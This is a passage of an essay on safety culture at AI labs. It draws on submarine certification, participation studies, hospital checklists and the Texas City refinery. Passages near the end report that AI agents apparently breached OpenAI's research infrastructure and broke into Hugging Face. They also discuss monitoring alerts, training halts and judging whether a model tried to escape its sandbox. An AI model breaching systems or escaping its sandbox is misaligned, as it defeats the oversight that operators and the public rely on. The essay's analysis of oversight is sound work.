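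Inside that boundary, certification depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, meaning records of measurements, tests and inspections that somebody else can check. For a pipe joint, these show what the metal was, who made the joint and how it performed under test. If the record is missing, the Navy treats the joint as uncertified, even if an experienced welder is sure that it is sound. If anybody opens a certified system for repairs, the Navy treats it as uncertified until new records show that they closed it properly. An AI lab that ran its safety cases this way would require checkable records that a sandbox was secure, instead of accepting a senior researcher's assurance.

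Auditors check the programme in two ways. A certification audit covers one submarine, when a yard finishes building it or completes a major overhaul. Auditors compare a sample of the records with the equipment on board and list deficiencies, which the yard must resolve before the Navy lets the submarine go to sea without restrictions. A functional audit covers an organisation, such as a shipyard or a design office, and assesses whether its methods reliably produce certifiable work. Auditors also watch people doing the job, since paperwork alone does not show whether a welder routinely follows the procedure.

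SUBSAFE also divides authority among programme managers, who handle cost and schedule, engineers, who set the technical requirements, and a separate office, which verifies compliance. A manager who is behind schedule can choose among the options the engineers accept but cannot approve a departure from the requirements. This fits oddly with Rickover's dislike of separate safety departments, and the Navy has used both approaches on the same ships. Rickover could rely on a few thousand people whom his programme had picked and trained, while SUBSAFE has to cover welders, foundries and suppliers across the country.

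### Counting the submarines

The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard, and it has never lost a submarine certified under SUBSAFE. Scorpion had not been through the full certification work, though Sullivan told Congress that SUBSAFE would probably not have saved it.

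How impressive this is depends on the earlier losses used for comparison. The table is based on the assumption that accidents would have continued at their old average rate for the 63 years since 1963.

| Earlier losses used for comparison | Old rate | Losses expected since 1963 | Chance of having none |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 from 1915 to 1963 | One every 3 years | 21 | Less than one in a billion |
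| The three after the Second World War | One every 6 years | 10.5 | About one in 36,000 |
| Thresher alone | One every 18 years | 3.5 | About 3% |

The top row is unfair to the older Navy, because many of those submarines were small, primitive boats from before 1930. Of the three lost after the war, one had a battery explosion and another collided with a surface ship, and SUBSAFE isn't meant to prevent either. That leaves only Thresher, and a rate based on one accident is little better than a guess. The rate is probably also too high, because the Navy started the programme in response to that accident. Nobody is certain why Scorpion sank, and if it counts against SUBSAFE's record, the chance of so few losses rises from 3% to about 14%.

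Nuclear submarines also replaced diesel ones, which had to run near the surface to recharge their large batteries. The fleet shrank, and designs, steel and navigation improved. The Navy never left half its submarines uncertified for comparison, which would have been unethical, so the effect of SUBSAFE cannot be separated from that of these other changes.

The strongest evidence that the SUBSAFE programme itself matters may come from an accident. In January 2005 USS San Francisco ran into an undersea mountain at high speed. The collision killed one sailor, injured most of the crew and tore open the ballast tanks in the bow. The pressure hull still held and the crew brought the submarine to the surface, which are the two things SUBSAFE certifies a submarine to do.

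The submarine safety program's own managers have been less confident than its record might lead readers to expect. After a series of faults in the mid-1980s, a senior review found complacency "fostered by past success", in Sullivan's words, and found that some people had begun to treat requirements as goals. The program had gone twenty years without losing a certified submarine, and that success had weakened habits that may have helped to prevent losses.

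In 2021, Elaine Thomas, the head of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, pleaded guilty to fraud for falsifying strength and toughness tests on steel castings for Navy submarines. She had been doing it since 1985, and about half of the foundry's Navy castings were affected. Some tests had to be done at −100°F, which she told investigators she thought was stupid. She was an expert who disagreed with a rule and could break it unobserved. Audits missed the fraud for three decades before a colleague noticed the altered test cards in 2017.

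## Giving staff a say in the rules

If Elaine Thomas, the foundry metallurgist, had been able to challenge the −100°F tests, the Navy might have changed the temperature, or she might have learned why the Navy kept it. Her fraud went beyond the cold tests, so this might not have stopped her. But many people at AI labs know enough to object to a rule, and explaining a bad rule to them doesn't give them a way to change it.

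Asking staff to help write a rule could make them more willing to follow it. They learn what the rule is for, and they can point out where it will get in the way of their work. A rule that fits the work is easier to follow. Staff may also feel that the company has treated them fairly, and in Tom Tyler's surveys, people who feel fairly treated by a company are more likely to see its rules as legitimate.

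How a lab should involve its staff depends on why giving them a say works. If it works mainly because people learn the reasons for the rules, a good explanation would achieve the same thing faster. If it works because staff help fix bad rules, the lab need only consult the few people who know the work best, and everyone else benefits from the better rules. The lab must involve everyone only if people need to feel that they had a part in the decision, and then the effect would fade as engineers joined who had no part in it.

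### The pyjama factory

The most famous study of participation took place in 1947 at the Harwood Manufacturing Corporation's pyjama factory in Marion, Virginia. Harwood often had to move workers to new tasks, and each move led to lower output and people leaving. Alfred Marrow, who ran the company, had studied under the psychologist Kurt Lewin, and Lewin's students had run experiments at the factory for several years. Lester Coch, the personnel manager, and the psychologist John French changed the jobs and piece rates (the pay for each finished item) of several groups and varied how much say the workers had.

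*Democracy and worker representation in the management of change* (Desmond and Wilson, 2018) describes how the experiment was set up. Managers called the control group into an office, told them that competition made the change necessary and took questions. A second group heard more detail and chose representatives to help design the new job and set the rate. In two smaller groups, every member took part.

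| Group | How the change came about | Output afterwards | Left within 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 workers | Managers announced it | Fell to about two-thirds of the old level and stayed there | 3 |
| 13 workers | Representatives helped design it | Returned to the old level in about two weeks | None |
| 8 and 7 workers | Everyone helped design it | Rose to about 15% above the old level | None |

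The two-thirds figure comes from a 2019 post on the business blog Learn2Reinvent, *What One Pajama Factory Story Can Teach Us About Resistance to Change*. Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen take the 15% figure from French's later account.

Only three people resigned, and if the way managers made the change had no effect on who left, all three would come from the control group about one time in 19. The follow-up is more persuasive. Managers broke up the control group after 32 days and scattered its members around the factory. Two and a half months later, Coch and French brought 13 of them back together for a new pressing job of similar difficulty and let everyone help plan it. This time the group quickly reached the output that managers wanted, so largely the same people had resisted one change and accepted another. However, five of the original 18 were missing, and they may have been the angriest.

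The groups differed in more than how much say they had. The control group pressed pyjamas, and Lewin had already singled out the pressers as a close-knit group that held its output down and turned on a member who produced too much. The other groups also heard a much more vivid case for the change. Coch and French showed them two similar garments and told them that the one made in 1946 had sold for twice the price of the one made in 1947. The experiment can't separate the effect of helping to design a job from the effect of a better explanation.

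The explanation was also doubtful. Desmond and Wilson point out that consumer prices rose 17% between June 1946 and March 1947, so a union official could have challenged the claim that the price of pyjamas had halved. The workers had joined the International Ladies' Garment Workers' Union only months earlier, and the union was supposed to negotiate their piece rates. William Gomberg, one of its officials, later said the union didn't know about the experiment. Marrow called that improbable, although he wrote that nobody had announced the research.

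Coch and French let workers influence how to increase output but not whether to increase it, and pay did not rise to match the extra output. Desmond and Wilson therefore read the study as a warning about managers who treat their own goals as everyone's. An AI lab that asks engineers to comment on a decision it has already made would be doing something similar, though its engineers are much better able to check what it tells them.

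Other attempts at Harwood and elsewhere did less well. Before 1947, Lewin had announced a "substantial permanent increase" in output from an experiment in which workers set their own targets, but output in the rest of the factory then fell steeply. When French tried to repeat that experiment, he at first got very different results, which he blamed on his lack of skill at leading democratically. He and his colleagues later repeated the 1947 study at other Harwood plants and in Norway, this time with the unions' knowledge. Desmond and Wilson describe these versions as less successful. In the Norwegian one, at a shoe factory, the groups with more say produced no more than the others.

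### What a vote adds to a reason

A long dispute between the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez bears on whether Harwood's workers responded to having a say or to the explanation. In Latham's experiments, people worked as hard towards an assigned goal as towards one they had helped to set. In Erez's, they did much worse with an assigned goal. The two designed a series of joint experiments, with their colleague Edwin Locke as a neutral third party, and published them in 1988. Much of the disagreement came from the instructions. Latham's experimenters had explained why the goal was reasonable, while Erez's had simply stated it. When an experimenter gave reasons, people with assigned goals did about as well as people who had helped to set theirs.

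This is encouraging for labs, because giving reasons takes much less work than consulting hundreds of engineers. But the volunteers in such experiments had no expert reason to think the goal was wrong, and the experiments didn't test what they would do unobserved.

Other experiments suggest that having a vote does raise output. In *Ceding Control*, Mellizo, Carpenter and Matthews (2017) put 320 people at the University of Valencia into 80 firms of one manager and three workers. The workers added up two-digit numbers for 14 minutes. They voted on whether to receive a fixed sum for each correct answer or compete for shares of a common pot, and at the same time the manager decided whether the vote would count. When the vote counted, output was 7 to 12 percentage points higher, after the researchers adjusted for ability and for the scheme people had said they preferred.

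Only 20 of the 80 managers let the vote count. In the other 60 firms the workers also voted, then learned both the result and that their manager had decided alone. Some of the gap may therefore come from workers being discouraged when they were asked and then ignored. A lab that invites comments on a draft rule and publishes it unchanged, without saying why, may be worse off than if it had never asked.

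Adding numbers is very different from following a safety rule. Mellizo and colleagues compare their result with a 2010 experiment by Pedro Dal Bó and colleagues that comes a little closer. Players voted on whether to change the payoffs of a game in which each of them did better by not cooperating. A computer sometimes followed the vote and sometimes ignored it and chose at random, so the same change could come from the players or from the computer. The change produced more cooperation when the players had chosen it. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show whether the effect would last through a few months of following an inconvenient rule.

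Evidence from real companies is broader but harder to interpret. Doucouliagos's *Worker Participation and Productivity in Labor-Managed and Participatory Capitalist Firms* pooled 43 published studies and found that productivity was higher where workers took part in decisions, but lower where laws required companies to give workers a share in running the firm. Well-run companies may simply be more likely to consult their staff, and higher productivity doesn't necessarily mean better safety.

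### Surgical checklists

Surgeons and intensive-care doctors are more like AI engineers than pyjama workers are, because they are experts who can usually get away with ignoring a rule. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported a trial of a 19-item surgical checklist in eight hospitals, in cities including Seattle, New Delhi and Ifakara, Tanzania. The operating team pauses before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room to confirm aloud details such as who the patient is and whether someone has counted the sponges. After the hospitals introduced the checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and major complications from 11% to 7%.

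Ontario then got its hospitals to adopt surgical checklists and made them publish how often they used the checklists. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The hospitals reported near-perfect use of the checklist, but deaths within 30 days only went from 0.71% to 0.65%, which was not statistically significant, and complications barely changed. The data were compatible with anything from a 20% cut in the odds of death to a slight increase.

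Lucian Leape, a surgeon and pioneer of patient safety, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that staff there had probably not really used the checklist. Someone can tick all 19 boxes after the operation, or read them out while nobody listens. Another possible explanation is that three months was too short for teams to learn a new habit. Ontario's patients were also much less likely to die to begin with, which left less to improve. In the 2009 trial, deaths had fallen most at hospitals in poorer countries.

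The 2009 figures may also overstate the checklist's effect. The eight hospitals had agreed to take part and had researchers on site, and the study had no comparison group. Even there, staff carried out all six safety steps that the researchers tracked for only 57% of patients, up from 34%. The contrast with Ontario fits the idea that experts follow a procedure better when they have adopted it themselves, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

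Ontario's near-perfect figures are a reason to distrust any published compliance rate, including the share of an AI lab's research jobs with an approved safety case.

### Why Michigan worked

A central line is a tube that doctors insert into a large vein, and it can carry bacteria into a patient's blood. In 2006 Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported on a programme in more than 100 intensive-care units, mostly in Michigan, that asked staff to follow five practices when using central lines. These included washing their hands, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine and removing lines that patients no longer needed. Infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days that patients had a line in.

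Newspapers and health officials credited a checklist, an idea that *The NASSS framework for ex post theorisation of technology-supported change in healthcare* calls a myth. The sociologist Mary Dixon-Woods and a team that included Pronovost tried to work out what else the programme had done. Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011), in *Explaining Michigan*, proposed six mechanisms:

- Units wanted to keep up with the others that had joined.
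- Regular meetings and calls turned them into a community that shared information.
- Staff came to see the infections as a problem they could solve themselves, and the programme took on some of the character of a social movement.
- Several different measures together built a commitment to doing better.
- Each unit saw its own infection rate, which made it hard to deny a problem.
- Leaders relied mostly on persuasion but sometimes threatened sanctions against units that lagged behind.

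The team put this list together as a theory after the programme had succeeded, and some team members had run the programme, so the list is better treated as a set of suggestions than as a finding. England provided a partial test.

Between April 2009 and March 2011, a government agency ran a programme called Matching Michigan in more than 200 English intensive-care units. The recommended practices were nearly the same as Michigan's. The infection rate was 3.7 per 1,000 days in the first units to join and had fallen to 1.48 by the end, matching Michigan's. But the units joined in four waves, and those still waiting improved as quickly as those already in the programme. Infections that patients had caught elsewhere in the hospital, which the programme did not target, fell just as fast. The programme therefore added little detectable improvement.

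Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, spent about 910 hours observing 19 English units, 17 of which had joined the programme. Of those 17, one had transformed its practice because of the programme, five had improved on work they were already doing, and 11 had changed little. The practices had been official policy since 2007, and staff felt the government was ordering them to solve a problem they had mostly solved. One consultant thought the only difference was wearing a hat, and in one unit somebody crossed out the title on the programme's file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan".

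Several people complained about how the programme was introduced. One consultant wanted a consultation so that the changes would seem to come "from within", and suggested that a professional society could have introduced the same practices. Instead, the consultant said, the programme was "dumped on top of us from above" and the units had no choice. A few doctors saw little evidence for the recommendation to wear hats and masks, and this made them doubt the rest of the programme.

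The unit that changed most had started with a high infection rate that nobody there had noticed. A young consultant used the figures to persuade colleagues, then had a senior nurse watch whenever a doctor inserted a line and encouraged the nurse to interrupt mistakes. The consultants had nurses watch them too, to show junior staff that the rule applied to everyone. Dixon-Woods and colleagues concluded that agreement among a unit's senior doctors and nurses was perhaps the most important influence on how it responded to the programme. Staff in other units described one enthusiastic consultant facing six who refused to use it.

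In that unit, the consultation that mattered was among a dozen or so people who worked together, not across the health service. An AI lab could copy it by having a respected researcher on each team adapt new rules to the team's work, with the authority to say that the rules apply to the team leader. The English study also suggests that this researcher needs to believe in the rules, because on many of the units that changed little, the people running the programme locally didn't believe in it either.

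### Falling rates and unused checklists

The English results are awkward for anyone who favours consultation. Infection rates had fallen before the programme began, during years of government targets and inspections that staff regarded as harsh and coercive. When the first units joined Matching Michigan, their rate was already less than half of Michigan's starting rate. Hospitals that resented the orders they received ended up with about the same rate as hospitals that had joined a movement.

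So either coercion worked as well, or something else was bringing infections down everywhere, such as better equipment or doctors reading the same research. A wider trend may also explain part of Michigan's improvement, and Pronovost's study could not rule this out because it had no comparison group. Later research gives the programme more support. In one study, deaths in hospital fell more in 95 participating hospitals than in 364 others in the surrounding region, although deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. In a randomised trial outside Michigan, hospitals using the programme improved faster than the general trend. The programme therefore probably did reduce infections in Michigan, but by less than the fall from 7.7 to 1.4 suggests.

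Part of the difference may also come from how infections were counted. Michigan asked infection-control staff from outside the intensive-care unit to report the figures, whereas English units chose their own method. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports a 60% fall in England but notes that units varied widely in how they detected and reported infections. Some units that found a high rate decided the data must be bad. Others took a low rate as proof they had nothing to fix, though their data weren't always accurate enough to show it.

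The observers saw things that the reports missed. Staff washed their hands reliably and most units used the right equipment, including the two that had never joined. But only eight of the 17 participating units understood that the checklist was meant to be used while a doctor inserted the line, and just two consistently used it that way. A junior doctor described putting in lines wearing only gloves, because a senior consultant did it like that and would have made the rest of the day miserable for anyone who objected. Everyone in such a unit might still have told a survey that they knew the procedure and supported it.

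### The slowdown of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). He explained that this "does not mean halting model training" but taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it. Without waiting for its rivals, Anthropic immediately committed to give a team of outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like access" so that they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same.

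Many staff had been asking for something like this. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that some AI workers were already urging top executives to pause until there were proper safeguards. After the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned that week, a colleague wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Altman had also told OpenAI staff at a meeting that the company was willing to slow down alongside its competitors.

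Harwood's managers set the goal and let workers help choose the means, whereas in September staff helped put the goal on the agenda and two chief executives chose the means. The Argentine business newspaper El Cronista reported that the weekend's announcements surprised employees at both companies, as well as the safety researchers the companies relied on to carry out the plans. According to people close to the companies, very little was ready. Many employees agreed that AI development should slow down but feared that carrying out the plans could put their work at risk.

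The outside evaluators caused the most friction, and one person described their access as a source of "conflict". Amodei's proposal would give them login credentials, laptops, entry to the offices and use of internal tools, and some staff worried that this would expose the companies' most valuable technology. The worry was reasonable, because each outsider's login is another that could be stolen. Labs were already limiting what their own employees could open, and OpenAI had tightened access further in recent months, partly to stop dishonest insiders from tampering with its systems.

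"Employee-like" also doesn't specify which employee the evaluator should resemble. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an institute that works on verifying AI, told El Cronista that most outside organisations have much less access than the full-time employee with the lowest level of permissions. The engineers who manage those permissions could have raised this before the essay came out and proposed alternatives. OpenAI had tried one that summer, when METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI lent the investigators laptops with the evidence on them, let them work at its San Francisco headquarters and allowed them to interview staff.

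Both companies defended themselves. OpenAI said that it took a more pragmatic approach than Anthropic and had already paused some frontier training. It added that giving outsiders meaningful access while protecting sensitive systems needs very careful design. Anthropic said that it had long worked with outside evaluators and planned to place one inside the company soon. These responses addressed whether the companies were serious, which few of the worried employees seem to have doubted, but not why the people who would have to build the arrangements heard about them at the same time as the public.

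In August, after OpenAI announced its own pause, Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that would make such a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. He had reasons to change his mind, because METR had published its investigation in the meantime and he thought AI progress had sped up sharply since the summer. But employees who had repeated the August argument to friends or customers might have liked to hear the new one before the public did.

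Announcing first and working out the details later can make sense. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, so a long internal debate about slowing down could easily have leaked. A public promise is also harder to water down than an internal draft, and wide consultation gives opponents time to weaken a plan. But Amodei could have kept the surprise and still said in the essay that the engineers who run the access systems were invited to design the arrangement by a fixed date.

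OpenAI came closer to giving staff a say on 28 September, when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company called its guidelines initial and expected them to change as it learned more, which leaves room for staff to correct them. Three days later it announced that it had dismissed the three researchers, two of whom said it had faulted their contacts with outside safety organisations. If outside evaluators are to work among employees, staff need to know in advance what they may tell the evaluators. Those who talk to evaluators every week are well placed to say where a proposed rule would be unclear.

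The newspaper accounts rely mostly on unnamed people, who may be more discontented than their colleagues. No one knows whether consulting the staff would have made them happier or improved the plan. But the reports do show that the objections were about practical details, which the objectors knew more about than the executives did.

### When to decide without asking

Consultation is the wrong response when a model is doing damage. 凤凰网科技's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026) reports, from the company's account, that on 20 July OpenAI found that AI agents had breached its research infrastructure. It shut down a service used for training, then reopened it with many new restrictions. The 30-minute limit that OpenAI set in August for clearing an alert leaves even less time for discussion. The monitoring software may take up to 30 minutes to raise the alert, according to Fortune's *OpenAI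 says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and a model can do a lot in an hour. Asking the run's owners for consent would take more time, and they have the most to lose from stopping it.

Staff can have a say in the rules before and after an emergency, but nobody votes while work is halted. Researchers know which harmless experiments are likely to set off an alert and which jobs lose weeks of work if stopped abruptly. A lab that consults them while writing the rule will get fewer false alarms, so fewer people will assume the next alarm is false. After each halt, the lab can ask whether it was necessary and change the trigger if it was not.

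Managers can have reasons besides speed to decide alone. In 1973, Victor Vroom and Philip Yetton set out a well-known method for deciding how far a manager should involve subordinates. Managers using it consider, among other things, whether they have enough information to decide well, whether the decision will work only if subordinates accept it, and whether subordinates share the organisation's goals. If the quality of the decision matters and subordinates don't share those goals, the manager may ask for their views but shouldn't let the group decide.

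AI engineers share the goal of safety more than most workforces do, but they also want to finish their experiments, and many own shares in the company. It makes sense to let them redesign the form they use to request access to model weights, and to take seriously any evidence that the access rule is useless. But a vote among engineers on whether the rule should exist would exclude most of the people a stolen model might hurt.

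Some rules also depend on secrecy. Engineers can comment on how much a monitoring system slows down ordinary work, but a lab that discusses exactly which file transfers set off an alarm is also telling anyone who plans to steal the weights. When an executive or regulator has already decided, the honest course is to say so and explain why. The workers in Valencia could see that their managers had ignored their votes, and engineers will also notice if their opinions make no difference.

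When a danger is real but less urgent than a breakout, a lab can bring in a temporary rule and consult staff while it is in force. It might end standing access to the weights on Monday, collect objections for a month, and publish by a stated date what it changed and which objections it rejected. Engineers would have to live with a flawed rule for a few weeks, but their complaints would be based on experience. Without a stated date, people who have heard many promises of a review will assume that the temporary rule is permanent.

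## Deadlines, pay and the cost of complying

An engineer can help write a rule, agree with it and still skip it in the week before a release. Managers who set a release date or offer a bonus rarely want less checking, but the date and the bonus both give the engineer more to lose by spending an hour on it.

### Pay and the work nobody can measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. In such jobs, performance pay also steers attention towards the measured parts. Earlier economic models treated each employee as having a single task, so paying more for results simply produced more results. The paper's leading example is a plan to pay teachers according to test scores, which critics feared would crowd out curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989 a South Carolina school caught a geography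 teacher passing out answers to the state tests to improve her own rating.

The same thing can happen to an engineer who cares about catching faults. The early hours of checking catch the most, so suppose that after h hours, another hour is worth 20 − 2h to the engineer. An hour spent on output, such as new experiments, is worth 8. The engineer keeps checking until the value of another hour falls to 8, after 6 hours. If the lab doubles the reward for output, so that an hour of it is worth 16, the engineer stops checking after 2 hours. The engineer cares about faults as much as before, and nobody has told them to check less. The lab sees output rise and may never notice that checking has fallen by four hours.

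The lab could also pay for checking. An extra 8 for each hour of checking would bring the engineer back to 6 hours, since 28 − 2h equals 16 when h is 6. But the lab can count only logged hours or ticked boxes, and paying for those would produce more of them whether or not engineers checked carefully.

Bonuses for badly measured work also expose employees to risk, and the employer has to compensate them for it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the measure contains random error, so a bonus partly rewards luck. An employee who dislikes risk values the bonus at ½ra²σ² less than its average payout, where a is the bonus rate, σ² is the variance of the error and r is how strongly the employee dislikes risk. If luck typically moves an engineer's bonus by $10,000 in either direction and r is 0.0001, the engineer values the bonus at $5,000 less than its average payout. Doubling the bonus rate raises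 that reduction to $20,000.

In the model, when one part of a job is hard to measure, bonuses for the other parts should be weaker. In the simplest version, where people's tiredness depends only on their total effort and the employer needs both tasks done, the best contract is a fixed salary, even if the employer can measure output perfectly. This assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, which seems true of AI engineers.

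Employers can also restrict competing activities or split up the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put the tasks that are easiest to measure into one job and the hardest into another, and offer strong bonuses only in the first. A lab would then pay its model builders bonuses for results and its model testers a flat salary.

### The compliance budget

Safety steps compete for people's effort with one another as well as with output. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they followed or ignored computer security rules. The employees put up with extra effort for the company's sake, but only up to a limit, which Beautement and colleagues call the compliance budget. They argue that managers should use it as carefully as money.

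Suppose an engineer will tolerate about 30 minutes of security work a day. Requests for access to model weights take 20 minutes, and deleting temporary copies takes 10. The lab then introduces a 10-minute daily log, which a manager reads. The engineer fills in the log and stops deleting the copies, because nobody checks those. The lab's figures show full compliance with the new rule, but it has displaced an older one that may matter more. In the earlier model, c ≤ pF + m, the burden c of following any one rule therefore depends on how many other rules there are.

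OpenAI tightened its sandboxes, cut standing privileges and introduced safety cases within about four months in 2026. Each change had a good reason, but the same researchers had to adapt to all of them.

Seventeen interviews are enough to suggest that a limit exists but not to show where it lies, and it probably varies. People who agree with a rule may put up with more inconvenience from it, and a habit such as locking a screen soon takes almost no effort. *“Comply or Die” Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013), a larger study involving two of the same researchers, supports the general idea. It drew on interviews with 126 employees and a survey of 1,256, and found that people broke security rules mainly because the rules got in the way of their work. But employees may prefer to blame a breach on their workload rather than their own carelessness, so both studies could overstate how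 much the effort of complying matters.

### Bonuses for having no accidents

If people put more effort into what they are paid for, a company could pay for safety directly. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), distinguishes two ways of doing so. Rate-based schemes reward workers for a low rate of reported injuries, for example with $100 each after a year without any. Behaviour-based schemes reward acts such as pointing out a hazard. GAO estimated that 22% of American manufacturers had rate-based schemes in 2010 and 14% had behaviour-based ones. Pressure from customers may encourage rate-based schemes. Among manufacturers doing contract work, 38% of those whose customers had asked for their injury rates ran such schemes, compared with 13% of the others.

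A worker can earn a rate-based bonus by avoiding injuries or by not reporting them. Several of the more than 50 experts and officials GAO interviewed suspected that such schemes discourage reports, especially when injuries are easy to hide and a whole team loses its reward over one report. Only two of the studies GAO found examined reporting, and neither found an effect. Both relied on workers' impressions of how often injuries were reported at their workplace, and only one, a survey of nurses, looked at a rate-based scheme. The question is hard to settle because researchers seldom have the medical records that would reveal an unreported injury.

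A lab would run the same risk if it paid teams a bonus for going a quarter without a security incident. It is often a judgement call whether a model tried to escape its sandbox, and the team would have a reason to call it a false alarm. Rewarding people for finding weak points in a sandbox gives them a reason to report problems, though it may also produce many trivial findings.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a unit and overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), cost targets made up 50% of the refinery's bonus scheme and safety 10%. In 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries, which by definition leaves out deaths.

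Three workers died at the refinery in 2004. That July, after the first death, managers told a visiting executive that the injury rate was the "best ever". On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery congratulated supervisors on safety efforts that had led a senior executive to "improve all of our payouts".

Injury rates mostly reflect frequent, minor accidents such as falls, so they are a poor guide to whether a tower is about to overflow. Preventing explosions is a separate task, called process safety, that depends on inspecting equipment and fixing known faults. The refinery completed 95% of its process safety tasks on time in 2002 and 79% in 2004, against a target of 90%. The manager in charge said the rate had dropped since the company removed it from the bonus formula in 2003.

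This is close to a before-and-after test of Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction, but other pressures were also growing. The refinery had nearly met a 25% target for cutting fixed costs in 1999, partly by cutting training and maintenance staff, and its new goals included spending 25% less on maintenance. The 95% figure may also overstate the refinery's performance. Investigators found a widespread habit of ticking off safety steps that nobody had done, and managers with a bonus at stake had a reason to declare tasks finished.

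Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees just before the explosion thought managers watched personal safety more closely because it "counted" for or against them, and found it more acceptable to skimp on equipment because the consequences might come later, when someone else was in charge. The survey also found that staff were unusually afraid of a catastrophe, so their attention had followed the bonuses less closely than the managers' had.

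An independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker also concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign of sound process safety, according to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*. BP said it strongly disagreed with many of the Chemical Safety Board's findings, Pitcher reported in the magazine Personnel Today. Accident investigators also have hindsight, which makes ignored warnings look more conspicuous than they were at the time. Still, the bonus weights and closure figures are documented.

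### A fine at the day-care centre

Fines can also change how people understand a rule. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres began to fine parents 10 shekels, about $3, for arriving more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents at those centres roughly doubled over the next weeks, and it did not fall when the centres dropped the fines after 12 weeks.

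In terms of the earlier model, the fine raised pF a little and lowered m by more. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting could now think of the extra time as something they had bought, for far less than a babysitter would charge. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents may instead have learned something from the fine. Before it, they could only guess how a centre would treat a parent who was often late, and from the fine they learned that the worst consequence was a small charge. Either explanation fits the fact that lateness did not fall afterwards.

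The study covered only a few centres for 20 weeks, and a fine of 500 shekels would surely have had a different effect. At an AI lab, though, almost any ordinary fine is small. If a team loses 2% of its bonus for starting a job without an approved safety case, a team with a deadline may decide that an early start is worth the money. If the lab halts the job instead, the team can't pay to keep it running.

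### What shares and scarcity do

Much of the pay at frontier labs comes as shares, whose value depends on the whole company. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that people take better care of an asset when they own the returns from it, so shares might make engineers more careful. An invented example shows that the effect depends on how much an engineer holds. If an engineer has $10 million of shares and a serious accident would cut the lab's value by 5%, the accident would cost the engineer $500,000. If skipping one review raises the chance of that accident by 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $500, less than the $1,200 that waiting cost in the earlier example. An engineer with $100 million of shares would expect to lose $5,000 and would wait.

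That calculation only works if the engineer believes the 1 in 1,000 figure. Someone who is sure the model is harmless expects no loss, however much the shares are worth. The share price also leaves out most of the harm to strangers, because it falls only as far as investors expect the company to pay for that harm.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, and an impressive release beforehand could raise the price. If it adds 1%, the engineer with $10 million in shares gains $100,000, though skipping one review seldom changes a release date. Employees who can sell soon after the listing keep the gain, while the buyers bear the loss from a later accident, much as managers at Texas City could leave a worn pipe to their successors. A lab could reduce this temptation by making senior staff hold their shares for several years.

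Only a small elite receives pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and their scarcity gives them influence over company decisions as well as their own pay. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised, Curi reports. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages to describe the episode. Staff also say they pushed the company to work with lawmakers, and OpenAI has since backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Researchers may be claiming too much credit, since OpenAI attributes its positions to what it sees in its own technology and executives were also facing a public backlash.

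A researcher with enough bargaining power to make a president back down could probably use that power either to get a release delayed or to get an exemption from a tiresome review. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must put safety first to keep their best researchers. If the investor is right, competition for staff promotes safety only as long as the most sought-after people want it.

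### When the release date wins

Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times article whose reporters saw the messages. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report.

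Large companies receive many warnings, and newspapers tend to cover the ones that came true. But the reported answer would have mattered even if nothing had gone wrong afterwards, because two employees learned from it which of its two aims the company put first.

Texas City had a similar case a year before its explosion. Near the end of a maintenance shutdown, workers found a pipe that had worn thin. Nobody repaired it, and after the restart it burst and caused a fire that did $30 million of damage. The refinery's own investigators blamed an "intimidation to meet schedule and budget" and concluded that the incentives might encourage people to hide mistakes.

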